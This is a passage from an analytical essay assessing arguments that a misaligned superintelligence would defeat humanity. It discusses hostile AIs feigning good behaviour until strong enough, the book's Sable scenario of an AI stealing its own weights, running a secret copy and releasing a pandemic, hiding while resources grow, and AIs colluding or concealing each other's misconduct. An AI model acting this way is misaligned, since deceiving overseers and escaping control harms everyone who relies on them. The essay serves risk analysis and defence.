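This is right about ignorance, but a count of possible goals gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. Suppose one goal in a thousand leaves room for humans. If training picked goals at random, the AI's goal would exclude humans 99.9% of the time. If developers can make each goal that leaves room for humans 9,000 times as likely as each of the others, the figure falls to about 10%. Kraus points out that engineers can pause training, test the result and change it, which nobody could do with natural selection,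 the book's main analogy. MIRI replies that present methods shape an AI's visible behaviour without reliably shaping its aims.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* disputes the premise more directly. It suggests that techniques like today's could probably produce AIs as reasonable and benevolent as the writer's friends, though it says this is not guaranteed. One reader compared this argument to objecting that a nuclear war would kill almost nobody if every country fired its missiles into the ocean. The comparison is fair if developers are very unlikely to produce such AIs, which is the point in dispute.

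The forecaster also doesn't know the AI's ranking of outcomes, which seems to break the first condition for predicting an optimizer. MIRI answers that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more control and no risk of being switched off. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where a friend is driving can still predict a stop for petrol if the trip is long enough. This answer works for goals that require a large share of the world's resources, but less well for goals that an AI could satisfy with few resources or by cooperating.

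MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene. Four premises that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have a 41% chance of all being true. For that chance to reach 90%, their probabilities have to average more than 97%. But if people build many such AIs, the forecast comes true if even one of them satisfies all four premises.

### Few good futures for either side

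Suppose there are 1,024 possible futures, of which eight suit humans and a different eight suit the AI. If nobody steers, every future is equally likely, so each side has a 0.8% chance of getting one it likes. If only one side steers, and does it well, the result will be one of that side's eight futures.

If both humans and the AI steer, we can no longer predict the outcome from the count. Each side is aiming at a target of seven bits, so any argument based on how small the human target is applies equally to the AI's. Relying on such an argument is the same mistake as predicting that White will win a chess game because White is a strong player, when Black is an identical copy.

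The choice of baseline can also make either target look improbable. Almost no random arrangement of the Earth's atoms contains living people. But if the baseline is the world as it would be next year without this AI, people almost certainly survive and the AI's preferred future is unlikely. Neither baseline accounts for what happens when people and the AI oppose each other.

The count does matter if neither side gets its way. In the example, 1,008 futures suit neither side. A conflict in which humans and the AI wreck each other's plans could end in one of these, so humans could lose everything without the AI winning. Humans therefore have to keep the world livable as well as stop the AI from reaching its target.

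MIRI treats an AI's motive to remove humans and its ability to do so as separate questions and gives separate reasons for each, rather than trying to settle the contest by counting. The two are easier to confuse in another of the book's illustrations, from *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, about a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans will soon hold the real power there, without predicting the day of the revolution or the new form of government.

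That forecast is convincing because we already know what humans and mice can do. If the laws gave control to the people of a neighbouring city, the arrangement would be just as odd, but the outcome would be much less certain, and we would need to know about the city's army, money and allies before predicting a revolution.

### How large the gap might be

The best reason to expect an AI to win is that the difference in ability could be enormous. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI compares the resulting conflict to one between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one.

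Thinking is only part of developing a weapon, and MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow the scientists down. A standard formula from computing shows by how much. If a fraction f of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With s = 10,000, the AI's thousand-year lead would take the following times to build up.

| Share of work that stays at human speed | Overall speed-up | Time to do 1,000 years of work |
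|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 99 times | 10 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 years |

MIRI expects the share to be small, because a fast thinker would plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment. Kraus accepts that such methods could yield large speed-ups but doubts they would make something like self-replicating microscopic factories easy to invent. Nobody has measured the share for the technologies that would matter, and a change from zero to 1% turns weeks into a decade, during which the AI's opponents would also be developing new technology.

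AIs might not need to be much smarter than people to defeat humanity. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, considers the danger from a very large population of AIs acting together. Their advantage would come from their numbers, so a forecaster would have to estimate how many could run at once and whether they would stay on the same side.

The forecast can be circular if it defines superintelligence as the ability to win. If "smarter than humanity collectively" means able to get its way against everyone else, the AI will win by definition, but a forecaster then has to show that the first superintelligence anyone builds will fit that description. If the phrase means better at every mental task, the definition doesn't settle whether the AI can win a war while running on a rented computer.

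### Moves that nobody expects

Chess players know every legal move, but a real conflict can be decided by a technology or a weakness that one side has never thought of. MIRI says that people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still have barely begun to cover the possibilities. This is a strong argument for the forecast, because having more possible actions helps the side that is better at searching through them, which would be the AI.

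*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI could win a contest for control of the future even if humans were better than it at some things. Its example is a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces that cannot get through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the rules end the game. Stockfish still beats every human from the normal starting position.

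One reader explained that such positions are rare and that fixing the fault had not made Stockfish enough stronger to justify the extra complexity. KataGo's error with rings was also rare until an opponent trained to create them. So a blind spot might not affect the AI's chances, or it might decide the contest if people find it in time and can force the situation where it matters. They would probably need a copy of the AI to practise against.

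### Waiting for a good moment

MIRI also argues that a superintelligent opponent would seem useful, or stay undetected, until it could win. Unlike a chess player, who has to start when the clock starts, an AI that can wait gets to choose a time when its chances are good.

If this is right, peaceful behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's aims. Suppose a harmless AI always behaves well, and a hostile one does so 95% of the time while it is weak. Good behaviour then favours the harmless explanation by only about 1.05 to one. But while a hostile AI waits, its developers might retrain it, investigators might discover its plans, or a rival might become stronger. MIRI itself says that the first AIs to attempt this kind of deception are bad at it, which gives people a chance to catch some of them.

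The AI could also prepare many plans at once, and MIRI notes that only one has to work. Twenty independent plans with a 10% chance each would give it an 88% chance of at least one success. Real plans would share weak points, though. If all twenty depend on the same secret computers, and there is a 50% chance that somebody finds and disconnects them first, the AI's chance of success falls to 44%. An early failure could also alert people to the remaining plans.

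### Chaos and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman question the third premise. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, software and parts of science. But they argue that the AI's opponents will be humans with powerful AI systems of their own, which do limited tasks, such as securing software or designing a product, and have no long-term plans.

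Their case depends on intelligence being less of an advantage in planning over years than in these shorter tasks. In weather forecasting, for example, sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks for later dates because small uncertainties grow. Eventually the best forecast is the seasonal average, which anybody can look up. Barak and Edelman expect wars, markets and politics to behave similarly, so a plan with hundreds of branching moves and countermoves would soon stop matching events.

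Barak and Edelman also compare the test scores of Swedish men in different jobs. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's entrance examination, and doctors about 1.2, though the company heads earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, three standard deviations above average. But these men all think at roughly the same speed, so their scores are weak evidence about a system that thinks thousands of times faster.

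One reader objected that the AI needs only one long plan to work, so the essay would have to show that it has no advantage in any possible plan. Another rejected the division of jobs, because mathematicians may follow a programme for decades while many company heads worry about the next quarter.

Another reply is that an AI wouldn't have to foresee the course of a conflict, just as the pinball mechanism that kept intervening didn't need to predict the ball's distant path. The AI could gain a little money or access, see what happened, and choose again. If it is better than its opponents at each short step, the gains could accumulate.

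Barak and Edelman also doubted that trial and error would train AIs to pursue distant goals. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI that is rewarded only after 100 actions gets the reward in 37% of attempts. With 1,000 actions, it gets the reward in only 0.004%. The calculation is correct when there are no intermediate rewards. But the essay dates from the time of GPT-3, and AI agents have since learned to work for much longer. The attacks on AISI's network lasted 15 hours, though that is still far shorter than a plan that takes years.

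The essay's most useful point is that comparing a future AI with today's population leaves out the tools people will have by then. How much those tools help depends on whether they are nearly as capable as the hostile AI and whether they stay under human control.

### Resources and early discovery

A far more capable side can still lose if it starts too far behind. The blogger titotal, who beat Stockfish by starting with an extra queen, thought that if people discovered a hostile AI early, they might defeat it even with a less intelligent AI under their control. He added that intelligence would be of little help against a missile heading for the AI's server farm at 800 km/h.

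Readers replied that the AI might be the one launching the missile, and that its knowledge is itself a resource. Another reader made the stronger objection that discovering a deception is a contest of intelligence, so the AI's advantage would help it avoid a situation where resources put it at a disadvantage. titotal had also conceded that having 30% more people would be a much smaller advantage than an extra queen in chess, since generals have often beaten much larger armies.

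How long the AI would have to stay hidden depends on how fast it can grow. If it begins with a millionth of its opponents' resources, it needs 20 doublings to catch up. If its resources double every month and there is a 10% chance each month that somebody discovers it, it has a 12% chance of catching up unnoticed. If they double every week, with the same monthly risk of discovery, the chance is 62%. MIRI thinks people underestimate such growth, particularly when machines or microbes can copy themselves. A company that has to buy computers and hire staff would grow more slowly and leave more traces.

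The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that steals the numbers that make up its own neural network, runs a secret copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus treats every obstacle Sable faces as an opportunity for defence. Better security at AI companies would make the theft harder, and better security at laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could continuously check another AI's messages and memory for signs of a plot.

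Kraus also finds it implausible that the world in the story pays so little attention. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing. AISI was already testing how well leading models could break into networks in 2026, which supports Kraus. But tests reduce the danger only if someone acts on the results, and MIRI argues that other companies would not stop just because one careful company did.

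### Copying the AI's strategy

Humans can keep their share of influence without being cleverer than a hostile AI, if they can do whatever it does. The idea comes from a proof that the second player has no winning strategy in certain symmetrical board games where an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

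In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied this to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong aims could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means things that can serve many purposes, such as money, knowledge or control of a company. For example, if the AI can make money by founding a company, people can found one too, with advice from their own AI.

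Suppose such AIs start with 1% of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AIs have the other 99%. If every group can copy the others' best strategies, the shares should stay about the same. The AIs' growing wealth would then not lead to human defeat, because everyone else's wealth would grow too.

Christiano introduced this as an assumption for use in other arguments, and did not claim that it is always true. Wei Dai, a researcher who discussed it with him, raised several difficulties, including that people may care less than the AI about the distant future. If both sides have equal resources and humans spend half of theirs on present needs, the AI will have two thirds of what remains for the long term. Christiano accepted that this could happen but thought it would be a one-time loss that left the basic process unchanged.

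Wei Dai also argued that people cannot copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that follows its owner's mistaken wishes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the owner needn't choose the strategy. The owner could tell the AI to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of it, instead of telling the AI to start a car company. The difficulty is then to build an AI that understands such an instruction and can be trusted to carry it out. If people can do that, they have solved much of the problem that MIRI considers unsolved.

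The board-game proof also depends on symmetry, and a war between humans and machines would not be symmetrical. A plague can kill people without harming computers, but people have no equivalent weapon against machines that would spare the computers they depend on. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore more convincing for economic competition under enforceable laws than for violent conflict. Even in an economy, Christiano warned, people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

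### Several AI systems

The forecast is easiest to state when one AI faces everybody else. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes this case from a world with a few competing AIs in a fairly stable balance, and from a world with an almost unlimited number of AIs.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to pull ahead, though they call whether this will happen a hard question. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they note that small differences can have very large effects. In a nuclear reaction, 100 neutrons dwindle to 13 after 100 generations if each produces 0.98 new ones on average, but grow to 724 if each produces 1.02. Similarly, human and chimpanzee brains are alike in many ways, but only humans built a technological civilisation.

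They also think that having several AIs would not save humanity, because the AIs could cooperate and leave humans out. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is honest, or jointly build a new AI that serves both their aims. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap. An AI that robbed humans would not necessarily seem untrustworthy to other AIs, just as a person who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief.

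*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further and argues that very capable AIs would independently discover the same best methods of reasoning. Each could then predict the others by examining its own conclusions, and they could make deals without communicating. This requires systems built by competing companies to reason so similarly that each would risk its survival on its predictions of the others.

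Two AIs with conflicting aims may still gain by joining forces. If each wants the whole world, they might both rather have an even chance of getting it than be switched off by humans. But the same reasoning allows one AI to join forces with humans against the other.

Suppose AI A and AI B each have 30% of the world's resources, and humans have 40%. The winning alliance takes everything the losing side has and splits it equally. With m = 4, the contest success function from the odds games gives A these prospects.

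| A's ally | Chance of victory | A's share after victory | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, against humans | 84% | 50% | 42% |
| Humans, against B | 97% | 45% | 44% |

A does slightly better with humans if they keep their promise. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that the humans will shut it down afterwards, its expected share with them falls to 39%, and B becomes the better ally. If A fears that B will betray it, allying with humans becomes more attractive again. The numbers are invented, but they show why the ability to make believable promises may matter more than how much the AIs' aims differ.

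Kraus points out that there could be billions of competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, many of which might oppose any single system that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep these agents on their side. Kraus answers that control might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This seems right, since a conspiracy among many agents could fail if even a few reported it early enough. But once fighting starts, having many AIs could make things worse for humans, who could die in a war between AIs that had no particular interest in killing them.

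### Whether an AI would have a stable ranking

All these arguments assume that the AI keeps pursuing the same outcomes. MIRI argues that an AI able to complete long and difficult tasks will also have this persistence. Anyone who finishes a large engineering project has to notice obstacles, change plans and carry on. A system that gave up or changed its aims whenever something went wrong would not be much use.

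Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* illustrates inconsistency with Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they are sour. If the fox later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply, it has either wasted effort jumping for grapes it doesn't want or missed a bargain on grapes it does want.

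The theorem describes agents whose choices are already consistent. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, and it places almost no restriction on the agent's utility function. A consistent agent could most prefer futures in which it obeys its owners.

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that even Stockfish-like programs lack the kind of goal the forecast requires. "Trying to win" describes very well how such a program chooses among legal chess moves. But the program doesn't look for extra games to win or interfere with its opponent's computer, and more training at chess would not teach it to. Every training environment is narrower than the world, so the essay argues that there is no reason to expect an aim that fits the training to extend to everything else.

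A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that the chess example was only meant to show that machines can outperform people at a mental task and pursue one end through a long game. The employee thought that chess programs do pursue a goal, but are safe because they can do so few things. The employee agreed that today's general systems may not pursue their goals very robustly, and that getting them to do so might be hard. The critic answered that it might also be unnecessary, since a theorem prover can be useful without pursuing goals in the wider world.

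Barak and Edelman give the example of a language model that maximises its total score for predicting words. Such a model could fill the page with "blah". The first few would score badly, but after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately on text that people had written. A system trained on short tasks therefore doesn't automatically learn to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward.

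This evidence is less reassuring for AI systems that companies train to complete long projects. Such training rewards persistence, though it doesn't necessarily produce one ranking that covers every situation. The forecast doesn't require perfect consistency, because an AI that pursued a harmful aim for a few months could do irreversible damage before its aim changed. But if its aims shifted every few hours, or depended on who was giving it instructions, a long secret plan would be much less likely.

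### Ability, resources and opponents

To apply the general argument to a particular AI, a forecaster has to estimate its relative ability and starting resources, and work out who would oppose it. A simple model shows how much the forecast depends on these estimates. In this model, as in the odds games, skill and resources each multiply the odds of winning, and m is set to 1, so ten times the resources give ten times the odds.

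| AI's skill advantage | AI's resources relative to its opponents' | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 800 rating points | One thousandth | 9% |
| 800 rating points | One tenth | 91% |
| 400 rating points | One thousandth | 1% |
| 400 rating points | One tenth | 50% |

The 400-point rows could represent the same AI as the 800-point rows, but facing opponents with better AI tools. The one-tenth rows could represent an AI that people discovered later, or one that other AIs had joined. Someone watching who can't predict any of the AI's moves would be right to bet on it in the second row and against it in the first.

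Nobody knows the real values, or whether a single number can measure skill across science, hacking, persuasion and war. Tests against active defenders could give some evidence of relative ability in one field at a time. An AI's access to computers, money and laboratories is easier to investigate, because companies and governments control much of it and can keep records. To predict who would oppose whom, we need evidence about whether AI systems report one another's misconduct or help to conceal it, and whether they still report it when they would gain from cooperating against humans.
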